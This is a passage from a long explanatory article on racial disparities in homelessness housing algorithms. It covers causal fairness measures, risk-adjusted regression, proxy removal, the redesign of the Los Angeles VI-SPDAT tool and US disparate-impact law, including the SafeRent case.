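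Kilbertus and colleagues draw the possible causes as a graph, with arrows from each cause to its effects. They define a resolving variable as one that race (or another protected attribute) influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from race to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

Suppose, in the example, that 600 people in each group have a disability. Doctors have documented all 600 in group A but only 400 in group B, whose members have less access to health care. Race therefore affects access to doctors, which affects documentation, which affects housing. An auditor who accepts documentation as a resolving variable will find no unresolved discrimination along this causal chain, but one who accepts only the disability itself will find some, because the chain doesn't pass through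 disability.

Kilbertus and colleagues also distinguish two starting points. A sceptic treats every causal chain from race to the decision as a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it. Someone with a "benevolent" view allows every chain unless it passes through a variable labelled a proxy. The sceptic would require a county to justify its documentation rule before using it, while someone with the benevolent view would allow the rule until somebody objected to it.

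Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no test based only on the statistical relationships between race, features, predictions and outcomes can determine in general whether discrimination is unresolved, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. More data of the same kind will therefore not always settle the question, and an auditor needs outside knowledge of how the criterion came to differ by race.

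### Exempting a feature

Dutta and colleagues divide features into critical ones, which the decision requires, and general ones, which may improve accuracy but must not add disparity. An employer hiring a software engineer could give full weight to a coding test even if men scored higher, but could use reference letters only in ways that did not widen the gap. A county might treat documented disability as critical, because supportive housing requires a disability, and neighbourhood poverty as general.

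Comparing people with the same documents is not enough to separate exempt from non-exempt disparity. Suppose the programme ignored documents, sent a nurse to examine everyone, and housed 40 per cent of disabled people and 10 per cent of others. It would house 280 people from each group, and race would make no difference to anyone's chances. But among people without documents, it would house 10 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, because a third of those in group B have a disability that no doctor recorded. The programme would therefore violate conditional statistical parity because it corrected for the faulty paperwork.

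An overall comparison can also miss a disparity among qualified people. Dutta and colleagues imagine a job advertisement that appears only to men with good coding skills and women with poor ones. Equal shares of men and women see it, but none of the women with good coding skills do.

A model can also single out a group by combining an exempt feature with another feature. In the housing example, everyone with a disability but no documents belongs to group B. A model that used both facts could give those people low scores, singling out members of group B without affecting anyone else. Dutta and colleagues would not exempt this kind of disparity, since documents alone could not have produced it.

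They propose a measure that handles all these cases:

non-exempt disparity = min Uni((Z, Uₐ) : (Ŷ, U_b) | X_c)

Z is race, Ŷ is the decision and X_c is the exempt features. The U terms are hidden causes unrelated to race, such as inherited illness. The formula divides them between Uₐ and U_b in whatever way gives the lowest result. Uni, short for unique information, is the information about the first bracket that the second bracket provides and the exempt features do not. The measure is zero if every feature is exempt, equals the total disparity if none is, and never rises when someone exempts another feature.

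An agency would need the true causal graph, including the hidden causes, to calculate it, and no housing agency has that graph. Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure based on observed data alone can meet all six of their conditions. Their practical substitute uses only race, the decision and the exempt features. It never indicates non-exempt disparity where there is none, but it would miss the disparity in the job advertisement.

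None of these methods identifies which features deserve an exemption. Dutta and colleagues assume that somebody has already decided.

### Controlling for a criterion that is itself the problem

Adjusting for a difference between people that is itself unjustified hides the disparity it causes, an error called included-variable bias. Analysts risk this error when they adjust for every recorded difference, as they often do to be careful. Datta and colleagues describe an employer that required a high-school diploma for jobs where a diploma had little to do with competence. Comparing only the Black and white applicants who had diplomas would have hidden the requirement's effect.

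The same thing happens in the housing example. Adjusting for documents puts group B ahead. Adjusting for actual disability, and assuming that the programme treats everyone without documents alike, gives a different result:

| | Group A housed | Group B housed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 240 of 600 (40%) | 204 of 600 (34%) |
| Not disabled | 40 of 400 (10%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |

Disabled members of group B are now 6 points behind. The Allegheny County regression that adjusted for eligibility can therefore measure only the disparity that remains if one accepts the eligibility criteria.

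*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018) proposes adjusting estimates of disparity only for what the decision is supposed to be based on. The paper tests this approach on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. An officer who stops someone may frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing, if the officer believes they have a weapon. A frisk is thus justified to the extent that it is likely to find a weapon.

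The method, called risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. The researchers first used all the information recorded before a frisk to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. They trained this model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, then applied it to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. Next, they compared frisk rates after adjusting for that estimate alone:

P(frisk) = logit⁻¹[θ(race) + g(estimated risk)]

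The function g describes how frisking rises with risk, and logit⁻¹ converts the total into a probability. θ(race) is the racial difference that remains among people with equal estimated risk. The researchers also tested how much unrecorded information, such as a suspicious answer, could change the result.

| Comparison | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to white |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 |
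| Adjusted for everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk only | about 2.0 |

The usual adjustment removed most of the disparity in frisks, while adjusting for risk increased it. Officers often gave reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. An estimated 2.7 per cent of the white people stopped were armed, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black people stopped, so on risk alone white people should have been frisked more often. The disparity would persist even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

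A single adjusted figure can still hide variation. At low levels of risk, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, and at high levels the order reversed. Similarly, in the housing example, group B is behind among disabled people and slightly ahead among others. Whether group B is worse off on average depends on how much weight the analyst gives each row.

The method's greater weakness is that it needs an outcome that means the same thing for every group. A weapon is either present or absent, but many housing labels are less reliable. For the health care algorithm described earlier, a risk-adjusted regression using cost as the outcome would have shown almost no disparity in who qualified automatically, because patients of both races with the same score cost about the same. The same regression using chronic illness as the outcome would have shown a large disparity.

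Jung and colleagues' check for hidden information does not by itself correct a biased outcome label. A later version of the method calculates how much the result could change for a given average error in estimated risk. An analyst could use it to estimate how biased the label would have to be to overturn a finding, but would need other evidence to know how biased the label is.

Jung and colleagues need to predict only what a frisk would find, because an officer who does not frisk someone will not find a weapon that way. Housing also differs from frisking because someone who gets no help might find a home anyway. An analyst must therefore decide whether to adjust for how badly a person will fare without housing or for how much housing would improve their life.

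### A criterion that tracks need

One position is that scarce housing should go to the people in most danger without it. On this view, if more white applicants have serious disabilities, more of them should get homes, and equal rates for each race would mean passing over sicker people for healthier ones. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in an experiment, where penalising a model for unequal overall rates made it give much less weight to the critical feature because it was correlated with the protected attribute.

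This defence depends on the criterion measuring need equally well for each race. In the housing example, nobody in group A who lacks documents is disabled, but a third of the people in group B who lack them are. The criterion is useful in both groups, but it misses disabled people in group B who have no documents.

Researchers could check whether this happens in practice by conducting medical examinations or, as with questionnaire scores, comparing death rates among people who did not get housing. If Black people without documents died as often as white people with them, anyone who cares about need should want to change the rule. If they died much less often, the racial difference in eligibility would be easier to defend.

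### A criterion shaped by earlier discrimination

Others argue that an agency passes on earlier discrimination when it applies a neutral rule to people whom landlords, doctors or police have treated unequally. The strength of this argument depends on the effects of that earlier discrimination.

If discrimination kept Black people from getting a diagnosis, the criterion is inaccurate, and the people who care most about need should agree to fix it. A county could do this by offering every applicant an examination. But discrimination could also cause a real difference in disability, which the criterion would measure accurately. In the earlier example, landlords' discrimination makes healthier Black people homeless, so a smaller share of Black homeless people have a disability. That gap would remain even if every applicant were examined.

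The disagreement is then about values, specifically how much weight to give a past wrong against a present illness. Someone who puts need first would still house the sicker applicant. A critic could reply that people who became homeless through discrimination have a claim to housing that doesn't depend on how sick they are. Histories of how applicants lost their homes would show how many people this affects, and research tracing the gap to causes other than discrimination would weaken the critic's case, but neither would settle how to weigh the two.

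Discrimination can also make people ill. A disability criterion would then direct more help to the group that suffered the discrimination. The origin of a racial difference is therefore not enough to determine which group the criterion favours.

### Those who gain most

A third position judges a criterion by whether it selects the people whom housing helps most. Need and benefit can point to different people, as these invented applicants show:

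| Applicant | Chance of being homeless in a year without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Omar | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Leah | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

A programme would choose Ruth if it put need first and Omar if it put benefit first. Leah is the most likely to have a home in a year, but the programme would make little difference to her. The providers HUD criticised for picking applicants likely to succeed as tenants were choosing people like Leah, and that choice is hard to justify by either need or benefit.

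Homelessness agencies have rarely measured how much their services benefit clients. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that statistical models in this field focused on clients' characteristics without connecting them to the services clients needed. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang et al., 2023) notes that neither the weights nor the cut-offs of the VI-SPDAT came from data on how well housing worked. It adds that equal outcomes would require considering whether a service works differently for different racial groups.

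Some evidence comes from St. Louis, where providers mostly served people first come, first served. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) used records of 13,940 households to predict whether each would ask for help again within two years of leaving the system. They made separate predictions for emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing and homelessness prevention. They then reassigned 10,043 of the households by computer, week by week, to minimise the expected number of returns without exceeding the places available.

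The predicted number of returns fell from 2,855 to 2,611. About 35 per cent of households moved to a service that suited them better, but 21 per cent moved to one that suited them worse. Capping the increase in any household's predicted chance of returning at 5 percentage points raised the total only slightly, to 2,644. These gains are probably overstated, because a search for the best predictions also selects some that are too optimistic.

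Assigning services by benefit mostly helped people in greater need. Among households that were already homeless when they sought help, 80 per cent moved to a better service and 10 per cent to a worse one. Among households whose head had a disability, 41 per cent moved to a better service and 19 per cent to a worse one, compared with 34 and 21 per cent of other households. This gives some support for using disability as a criterion on grounds of benefit, though the difference is small.

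The type of disability also matters. In *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery* (2023), the same researchers estimated that households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) were 6.1 points less likely to return after transitional housing than after rapid rehousing. Families with children and fewer than two of these problems did 3.2 points better in rapid rehousing. The researchers originally counted mental illness as one of the problems, but dropped it after finding that people with mental health problems did relatively badly in transitional housing. Because they changed the definition after seeing the results, the 6.1-point estimate needs testing on new data.

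The evidence on race is more limited. About 83 per cent of the heads of household in the St. Louis records were Black, leaving few white households for comparison. Kube and colleagues found no clear racial difference in whether transitional housing or rapid rehousing worked better, and none of their simulated allocations disproportionately favoured Black households. By contrast, *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat et al., 2022) suggests that Black homeless people may benefit more on average from intensive services. If that is true of supportive housing, a criterion that gave Black people fewer places would be hard to justify on grounds of benefit.

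In other programmes, there is little reason to expect that the people with the greatest need will benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research on unemployment insurance in which people's predicted time out of work was generally unrelated to how much services helped them. It also notes that there can be strong moral reasons to help the worst-off even when others would gain more.

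How much applicants benefit from housing aid can depend on discrimination. If landlords turn away Black tenants who have rapid rehousing subsidies, the subsidies will help Black applicants less, and a model that ranks people by expected benefit will give them lower priority. Someone who favours allocating aid by expected benefit would need to know whether the smaller gain came from the applicants' circumstances or from the landlords' discrimination, since a county could address the discrimination.

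The St. Louis studies could not test the disability requirement for permanent supportive housing, because households seeking help for the first time hardly ever received that housing. A county with more top-scoring applicants than vacancies could choose among them by lottery and compare outcomes for winners and losers of each race. This would show who benefits most among people who already qualify. It would not show how supportive housing affects people without a disability, because federal rules exclude them from the lottery. Testing the requirement itself would take a programme whose funding is not subject to those rules.

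## Does removing proxies, or adding race, reduce the disparity?

An agency that considers a racial gap unjustified can remove the features that contribute to it, change how the model handles race, or replace the scoring tool and the rule that turns scores into places. The eviction example lets us compare the options that change the model. An eviction adds 20 percentage points of risk, and 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B have one on record. Members of group A also have another 10 points of risk that no feature captures. True average risk is 0.32 in group A and 0.18 in group B.

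| Model | Score with an eviction | Score without one | Gap in average scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.65 |
| Eviction dropped | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Eviction transformed | A 0.33, B 0.37 | A 0.13, B 0.17 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Race averaged out | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.65 |
| Race used openly | A 0.40, B 0.30 | A 0.20, B 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.68 |

### Dropping or transforming features

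Dropping the eviction record closes the gap by giving everyone the same score, which makes the model no better than guessing. A milder option is to subtract the group's average from each person's value, so that the feature is no longer correlated with race. An eviction then counts as 0.4 in group A (1 − 0.6) and 0.6 in group B (1 − 0.4). The groups' average scores are then equal, and the AUC falls only to 0.61. But the agency has to know each person's race. Evicted members of group A also get a lower score than evicted members of group B, although their risk is higher.

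Dropping a feature reduces accuracy less if the feature predicts race but has no effect of its own on the outcome. In the earlier 100-feature version of the example, 99 features were like this, and dropping them would cut the gap from 0.121 to 0.044. The model would still lose some accuracy, because it had been using them to reconstruct the missing 10 points of risk.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested proxy removal on seven public datasets of real data. They measured unfairness mainly as the gap between groups in hit rate, the share of people with a good outcome for whom the model correctly predicts it. They measured proxy strength by the AUC of models trained to predict the protected trait from the other features. They summarise such measurements in a "data bias profile", meant to help developers choose a remedy.

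Two of the profiles led to opposite predictions. In Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict income, the other features revealed almost perfectly whether someone was married (AUC 0.99). In Folktables, newer census data used to predict employment, they revealed only weakly whether someone was white (0.68). When Ceccon and colleagues removed from each dataset the feature most correlated with the protected trait, unfairness fell sharply in Adult but barely changed in Folktables.

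The Adult dataset was an easy case because it lists family relationships such as "husband". Folktables started with a gap of only 5 points. Data on criminal defendants would be a harder test. The gap between white and Black people there was 17 points, but the features predicted race about as poorly as in Folktables (0.69), so there is little proxy information to remove.

Proxies increased the disparity most when the labels were wrong. The researchers relabelled some people in the disadvantaged group who had good outcomes as having bad ones, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered data. In Adult, relabelling a fifth of high-income women widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55. In Folktables, relabelling every employed person who was not white widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points, a change that was not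 statistically significant.

The false labels lowered the Folktables model's hit rate for white people too, because a model that cannot distinguish two groups cannot confine an error to one of them. When Ceccon and colleagues removed proxies from Adult one at a time, false labels widened the gap less and less. On a waiting list, where only the order matters, spreading an error over everyone is a real improvement if the groups have equal needs. If their needs differ, a model without proxies will also fail to reflect that difference.

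### Averaging race out

Another approach keeps every feature and removes only the part of its weight that comes from standing in for race. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed it in 2011 for models that profile people statistically, and actuaries have since developed a version called discrimination-free insurance pricing. The modeller trains with race as an input, works out what each person's score would be under every race, and averages the results using each race's share of the population:

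score(x) = Σ E[Y | x, r] × P(r)

Here E[Y | x, r] is the predicted outcome for someone with features x and race r, and P(r) is the share of the population with that race. In the eviction example, everyone with an eviction gets a score of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35, and everyone without one gets 0.15. The weight on an eviction therefore falls from 0.22 to its true value of 0.20.

The score gap falls only from 0.044 to 0.040 because nearly all of it came from a real predictor that is more common in group A. The car insurance data described earlier suggest a similar result, since the added controls removed only about a ninth of the effect for African Americans.

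Averaging reduces the gap more when many features encode race. With the 100 features, it would cut the gap by two-thirds, from 0.121 to 0.040. But this is also when averaging is hardest to do well, because estimating what race adds requires people of different races with similar records. The better the records predict race, the fewer such people there are. If the records predict race perfectly, there are none, and the score "under the other race" is a guess.

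The groups' shares of the population can matter too. Suppose an eviction adds 30 points of risk in group A but 10 in group B. If the groups are the same size, the averaged weight is 20 points. If group A makes up a fifth of the population, the averaged weight is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points, less than half the risk an eviction adds in group A.

Averaging can also correct for some errors in the label. If the records understate group A's outcomes by the same amount whatever a person's features, the model attributes the shortfall to race, and averaging then lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Averaging does not help when the features contain the same error. The health care algorithm, for example, used past costs to predict future costs, and past spending on Black patients was already too low for how ill they were.

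### Using race in the prediction

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three economists argued that hiding race from a model is a mistake even for someone who cares about racial equity. They recommended that an agency first predict as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then pursue equity by setting thresholds, which can differ by group. In their test case of college admissions, including race raised both the predicted performance of the admitted students and the share who were Black.

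The gain comes from ranking people better within each group. Imagine 1,000 homeless people in each of two groups, half of whom have a jail record and half a hospital record, with these chances of serious harm:

| | Jail record | Hospital record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% |
| Race-blind prediction | 30% | 25% |

The county has 500 housing places and wants to give 250 to each group. A race-blind model ranks people with jail records first in both groups, so 250 × 0.40 + 250 × 0.20 = 150 of the people housed would otherwise have come to harm. A model that uses race ranks people with hospital records first in group B, which raises the total by 25, to 100 + 75 = 175, with the same racial split.

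This depends on features predicting the outcome differently for different groups, or on weights that partly capture the effect of race. In the eviction example, the ranking within each group would not change, so there would be no gain if places were split equally between the groups.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group in the eviction example compete for 500 places under a single threshold. The race-blind model ties 1,000 people on the top score, and a lottery among them would give about 300 places to group A and 200 to group B. With race in the model, all 500 go to group A. Adding race raises the number of people reached who would have had the bad outcome from 180 to 200, but many people would find that allocation intolerable, even more so if the places were tax audits.

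The more serious objection to using race is that the label may be flawed. The health care algorithm was trained to predict cost, so if it had known each patient's race, it could have learned to give Black patients lower scores. The case for using race is therefore strongest when the label means the same thing for every group, which is rare in this field. Many people also object in principle to giving someone a worse score because of race, however accurate the score is, and US law is a large obstacle.

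### Rebuilding the questionnaire in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles study that found the VI-SPDAT little better than guesswork was part of a project to replace it. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* describes the project, which ran from 2020 to 2023. A 20-member advisory board, mostly people who had been homeless, rewrote questions and voted on the wording. The board and a group of officials and funders jointly decided what the tool should predict.

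They chose a label that counts any of five events in the two years after an assessment:

- an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility
- a stay in a county psychiatric crisis unit
- a jail booking or probation
- a substance use diagnosis at a county facility
- a death recorded by the coroner

The researchers had also considered deaths alone, but the records captured only some deaths, and the people who died were much more likely to be white than the system's clients overall.

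The data covered 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people between July 2015 and October 2018. The researchers reweighted the existing VI-SPDAT answers to predict the label, then adjusted the result for equity. Their measure of equity was how much risk a tool missed among people who later came to harm:

missed risk = E[1 − p | Y = 1]

Here p is the tool's predicted chance of harm, and Y = 1 means that harm occurred. Someone who came to harm after the tool predicted a 40 per cent chance counts as 60 per cent missed.

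| | VI-SPDAT | Reweighted for accuracy only | Final tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Missed risk, white | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.6% |
| Missed risk, Black | 60.0% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Missed risk, Latino | 57.3% | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Black–white gap | 5.9 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

The final tool nearly closed the gap, but mainly by missing more risk among white people. It also missed slightly more among Black people than the VI-SPDAT had. The version reweighted for accuracy alone had already cut the gap by more than half, and it was the only one that reduced missed risk among Black people.

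A tool can miss the same share of risk in every group and still be useless. One that gave everyone a 40 per cent chance of harm would miss 60 per cent of the risk in each group. But of the tenth of people the final tool ranked highest, 57 per cent came to harm, compared with 49 per cent of the tenth ranked highest by the VI-SPDAT. The version built only for accuracy missed 3.8 percentage points more risk among Black women than among white men, and it opened a new gap of the same size for people over 60. The final tool brought both gaps below 1 point.

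The researchers made the adjustment by using race in training, but the tool itself does not ask about race. Among white people who had come to harm, they relabelled those with the lowest predicted risk as unharmed, then relabelled the same number of high-risk people from other groups as harmed. They trained the model on these false labels, tested it on the real outcomes, and varied the number of people relabelled until the AUC was above 0.60 and the gaps were below 1 point.

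Policing strongly affects the score. The model gave 14 points to people the police had detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months, while other questions were worth one to three. The researchers cut this to five, still the most for any question. The label also counts jail bookings, so heavier policing of Black people could raise their scores for reasons unrelated to the danger they are in. The near-equality in the table applies to this label and might not hold for deaths.

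The accuracy analysis needed only nine questions. Members of the advisory board and the planning group thought that was too few, and the final version has 19, down from 35. It no longer gives a point for failing to take prescribed medicine, but it still includes a question about whether a broken relationship, family or friends led to the person's homelessness. Wilkey and colleagues had criticised both. Interviewers now tell people that they won't be punished for admitting to drug use. They are also supposed to build some trust before asking the questions, instead of asking everything at a first meeting.

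These changes might matter more for racial gaps than the weights, if Black people had been leaving things out of their answers. Nobody has measured that yet. All the accuracy figures come from answers to the old questions. In the pilot of the new questions, almost all of the 49 clients said they were comfortable with the interview, but the pilot did not keep their answers to the questions.

Even perfectly accurate answers might not be enough to predict risk well. The model the researchers built from about 100 features, including county health, benefits and justice records, had an AUC of 0.83. Its greater accuracy compared with answers alone is a strong argument for using administrative records, as Allegheny County does, even though some people have few records.

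### From a score to a home

CESTTRR says that a fairer score does not by itself make housing allocation fair, and its figures support this. Black people made up about 48 per cent of the assessments in the test data. They would make up 45 per cent of the people scoring 17 or more on the new tool, the level at which the researchers recommended priority for supportive housing. But they received 51 per cent of the supportive housing allocated between 2016 and 2018, a larger share than any of the score thresholds would have given them. This supports the Los Angeles agency's claim that the VI-SPDAT's racial gap did not lead to a similar gap in placements. It also means that following the new score strictly could have reduced the number of Black people housed.

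Another weakness is that the gains in accuracy and equity fade below a score of 17, and only about 5 per cent of people would have scored that high. About 8 per cent of people had received supportive housing within a year of their assessment, so a county that offered housing in order of score, highest first, would soon reach the less reliable part of the ranking.

The researchers also simulated replacing the ranking with a program that assigned people to types of housing according to how much each type was likely to help them, given the supply. The share of people who stayed out of homelessness for two years rose by at least 1.9 percentage points. Requiring the program to favour racial minorities, in either the places they received or their outcomes, lowered that share by no more than 0.01 points. These simulated results depend on the assumption that the records capture everything that affects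 both who gets housing and how they fare.

A county generally can't give two groups equal numbers of housing places and also get equal outcomes. Suppose that 40 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would leave homelessness without help, and that housing raises the rate to 80 per cent in both groups. With 100 people in each group and 100 places, an equal split would result in 60 people in group A and 70 in group B leaving homelessness. To get about 67 in each, the county would have to give group A 67 places and group B 33.

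### What Los Angeles adopted

Los Angeles changed its allocation rule before it changed its questionnaire. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) allowed adults below the minimum VI-SPDAT score of 8 to qualify through a case conference, and staff ranked people mainly by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a programme. The guidance also changed the preference for applicants with identity documents into a requirement that staff could waive only in limited circumstances. For a new building, the system invited two applicants for every unit, and the property handled applications in the order they arrived.

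Each of these rules could produce its own racial gap. Black adults in Los Angeles were less likely than white adults to get points for a long history of homelessness, and rewarding people who submit forms quickly favours those with a phone and an attentive case manager. LAHSA's *Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System Shifting to Document Ready Housing Referrals* (2023) presents the document rule as a way to fill homes faster, a reasonable aim when thousands of new units are about to open.

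The new questionnaire, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT), followed in 2025. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) says that providers would start using it as they completed training during the year, and that an evaluation would check whether people of color got fairer scores. The county was still running courses in April 2026, according to its *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. The county does not seem to have published any results on scores or placements by race.

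The role of the score is also unsettled. In December 2025, a committee report to the Los Angeles City Council (2025) recommended asking officials whether HUD's rules require the city to rank people by need the way it does, and whether the score threshold was leaving supportive housing empty.

### Replacements elsewhere

The Continuum of Care for Fresno and Madera counties in California commissioned a new tool, CESMAT, whose developers analysed the old one, the VI-SPDAT, as part of the work. In *Racial Equity Analysis of Fresno and Madera VI-SPDAT Data*, Morales, Crisosto and colleagues (2024) examined data on 1,369 single adults and found that people of color answered "no" to most of the yes-or-no questions more often than white people. They conclude that the VI-SPDAT steered people of color towards rapid rehousing instead of supportive housing. Their test does not support this, because the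 racial differences in recommended housing were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.52).

CESMAT's questions are meant to address the problem of missing diagnoses. As well as asking about diagnosed conditions, it asks whether people have a regular doctor and insurance, and whether a health problem has gone untreated while they were homeless. Someone whose lack of medical care once lowered their score could now score higher. But supportive housing still requires proof of a disability, so the same person could reach the top of the list and be turned away for lack of a diagnosis.

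There is little evidence on how such tools perform in use. HRAC, a homelessness research centre at Portland State University, lists its analysis of a tool developed in 2022 for Oregon's "Balance of State" area as complete, but the project summary gives no findings. Hennepin County's *Dropping racially biased tool create more equitable access to services* credits the end of the VI-SPDAT with fairer access in the Minneapolis area, but the county was assessing its own decision. Allegheny County remains the best-documented case. Cheng and colleagues found that the enrolment gap there persisted after the change of tool.

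Seattle's county is moving in the opposite direction from Los Angeles. In a June 2025 presentation, the county's homelessness authority said it planned to stop ranking people by how long they say they have been homeless and to use an assessment instead, because length of time ignores other risks, such as medical conditions and domestic violence (KCRHA, 2025). It eventually wants to return to administrative data, which it considers less invasive. If both places published enrolment by race before and after their changes, the comparison would be more informative than another study of scores.

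### The gap that eligibility leaves

The remedies differ in which causes they reach:

| Remedy | Real predictor more common in one group | Weight that absorbs race | Label that misjudges need | Eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop proxies | Removes its effect, at a cost in accuracy | Reduces it | Can spread the error across groups | No effect |
| Average race out | No effect | Removes it | Corrects a uniform error only | No effect |
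| Use race openly | No effect | Removes it | Can make it worse | Separate thresholds can offset it |
| New questions or label | Depends on the questions | Depends on the training | Can correct it | No effect |
| New allocation rule | Can reduce its influence | Can reduce its influence | Can reduce its influence | Can change local rules |

In the earlier eligibility example, 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B were eligible, and half of the eligible people in each group scored above the threshold. That put 20 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B above it. If eligible people in the two groups already had equal scores, changing the features or the label would not close this gap. To select 20 per cent of each group, the county would have to select half of the eligible people in group A and two-thirds of those in group B, which would require a lower threshold for one race.

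Changing the eligibility criteria avoids this, but Los Angeles can change only some of them. It wrote its own rule on identity documents and could relax it or pay for the documents. Federal regulations set the disability requirement, and a county that uses federal money for supportive housing has to apply it whatever tool it adopts. Los Angeles could still pay doctors to assess people who have no diagnosis, which would make more people eligible without changing the federal definition.

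## What does the law say about neutral criteria and proxies?

People can challenge a neutral criterion under American law on two grounds. One is disparate impact, meaning that the criterion harms a racial group without enough justification, whatever the intent behind it. The other is disguised disparate treatment, meaning that someone chose the criterion because of its racial effect. Since April 2025, the federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact claims and promoting claims of disguised disparate treatment. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring disparate-impact claims in housing cases.

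### The disparate-impact test

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* recounts. The case, *Inclusive Communities*, was about where Texas supported subsidised homes. HUD had already set out a test in a 2013 rule. It has three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a specific practice causes a racial disparity, or predictably will.
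2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

Suppose a Black client sued Allegheny County for using chronic homelessness to break ties between people with equal scores. After the county changed its tool in 2020, 35.4 per cent of Black clients and 38.6 per cent of white clients were chronically homeless, so Black clients were 92 per cent as likely as white clients to get the preference. Federal hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, but the Fair Housing Act has no fixed threshold. The 3.2-point difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.12), although the 4.6-point difference before the change almost certainly was not.

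The client would also have to link the criterion to enrolment, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court required "robust" proof of causation. Even if the county had housed only chronically homeless people, the criterion would have explained less than half of the enrolment gap. The Court also said a claim should fail if federal law leaves the defendant too little discretion. That would probably defeat a challenge to the disability requirement, which federal rules impose. The tie-break is easier to challenge, because HUD only recommends priority for chronically homeless people and local bodies decide whether to adopt it.

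At the second step, the county could say that it wants to house the people who would otherwise stay homeless longest, but it would need evidence that time already spent homeless identifies those people. At the third, the client could point to the county's own estimate that a predictive model would prevent 120 per cent more shelter days than the federal criteria. But the client would also have to show that the model narrows the racial gap. The county has not published the model's effect on that gap, so the client would probably lose on the present evidence.

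### Louis v. SafeRent

The best-known lawsuit over a housing score ended before a court reached the second step. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of a tenant's rent. A property manager rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, which a private company calculates for landlords, even though she had references showing 16 years of on-time rent payments. Louis, another Black applicant named Monica Douglas, and a community organisation sued in May 2022.

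The plaintiffs alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored housing vouchers. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers. The plaintiffs argued that the score therefore understated these applicants' ability to pay rent, partly because it left out a feature that would have helped them.

Massachusetts forbids landlords to discriminate against tenants for using a voucher, so the plaintiffs could challenge the treatment of voucher holders directly under state law. Because federal law has no such rule, they had to argue in their Fair Housing Act claim that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

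SafeRent argued that the Act did not apply because landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets a home. Judge Angel Kelley rejected this argument in July 2023 and let the federal claim go ahead. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the scores were discriminatory. But it suggests that a company that designs a scoring tool can be liable along with the landlord or agency that uses it.

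SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The company agreed to stop scoring voucher holders nationwide for five years unless an outside body validated the score. Landlords could still look at voucher holders' credit and eviction records, and SafeRent could still score Black applicants who had no voucher. No court decided whether predicting missed rent justified the score, or whether counting the voucher would have been a workable alternative.

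### Criteria chosen for their racial effect

Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because lawmakers had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of it. Since officials rarely admit a discriminatory purpose, courts look at circumstantial evidence, such as the history of a decision, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time.

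The Coalition for TJ, a parents' group, used this theory to challenge the admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020, the school board dropped the entrance test, reserved places for the top students at each middle school, and gave credit for factors such as poverty. Application readers did not know applicants' race. The parents argued that the board had chosen these criteria to reduce the number of Asian American students, whose share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

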